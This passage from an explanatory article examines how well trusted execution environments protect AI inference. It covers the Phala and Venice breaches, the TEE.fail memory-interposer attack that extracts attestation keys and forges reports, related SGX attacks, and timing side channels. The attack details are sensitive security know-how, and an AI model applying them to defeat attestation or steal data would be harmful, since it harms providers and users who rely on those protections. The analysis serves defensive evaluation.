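A TEE also cannot protect data that never enters it. Phala, another provider that offers only TEE-based inference, was breached in 2026 while the affected server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attacker also had to get into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped this attack if Phala had used it properly. He believes Phala was among three providers that the marketplace OpenRouter dropped after HD Moore's experiment with test credentials,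 but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Moore's employer named the three.

At Venice, which resells access to such services, the weak point was in the encryption between the user and the TEE. The key for encrypting the model's answer was in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrote every time. An insider could have inserted their own key and read the answers, even if the machine running the model passed every attestation check. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this.

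### TEE.fail and other physical attacks

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues described a way to forge attestation. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot, and records the traffic. The researchers built one for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

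The traffic is encrypted, but current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. An attacker can therefore record the results for known values and recognise them later, without breaking the encryption. The researchers could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted there. The attack requires control of the host's software and access to its hardware, and a provider's staff may have both.

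Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that the processor in a fully updated Intel machine uses to authenticate its reports. With this key they could sign false reports for any computer. They also passed the check while running GPU work without protection, by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different machine as their own. In the spot job, the key server would have sent the decryption key to a machine whose operator could read everything. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature AMD had added to counter earlier attacks of this type.

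Two related attacks on Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, had appeared shortly before. According to Intel, WireTap passively recorded encrypted memory, while Battering RAM made different addresses point to the same memory location, which let it read and change protected data.

Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will prevent such attacks, and Intel (2025) confirmed this after TEE.fail. Intel also told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. An older version of SGX for PCs resisted these attacks because it encrypted the same data differently on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. It could also protect only 512 MB of memory, compared with 1 TB for the server version.

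Some services have instead begun to check where a machine is. A key server can require proof that the processor is in a recognised cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure building. These checks make it harder to use a forged report from a home computer. They don't protect a customer from a technician inside the approved building, so the customer again depends on the provider's physical security and staff.

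### Which intruders the technique stops

An operator can still try to infer data from timing without touching the hardware. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred data from a protected virtual machine by observing shared parts of the processor, such as its cache. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its guidelines for software inside the virtual machine. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (October 2025) describes another attack of this kind, which required full control of the host and a modified hypervisor. Flashbots concluded that its own products, which use TEEs, weren't directly affected because it trusted its cloud providers not to tamper with the hypervisor.

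| Intruder | Does confidential computing stop them? |
|---|---|
| Someone who steals a disk, or the next customer | Yes, if the files are encrypted, the key isn't on the disk and the GPUs clear their memory |
| A curious operator with root access to the host | Yes for reading memory directly; timing may still reveal some data |
| An operator with an interposer and control of the host | No, on the Intel and AMD processors that the researchers tested |
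| Someone elsewhere with a stolen attestation key | Only if the key server also checks the machine's location or identity |
| Someone who breaks into the software inside the TEE | No |

The technique would therefore help the spot job most against a thief who has stolen the cloud provider's administrator login. It wouldn't help against a malicious tool that the team itself had installed, because the tool would also be inside the protected virtual machine. Encryption can even make theft by such a tool harder to notice, since the provider's monitoring can't see into the machine.
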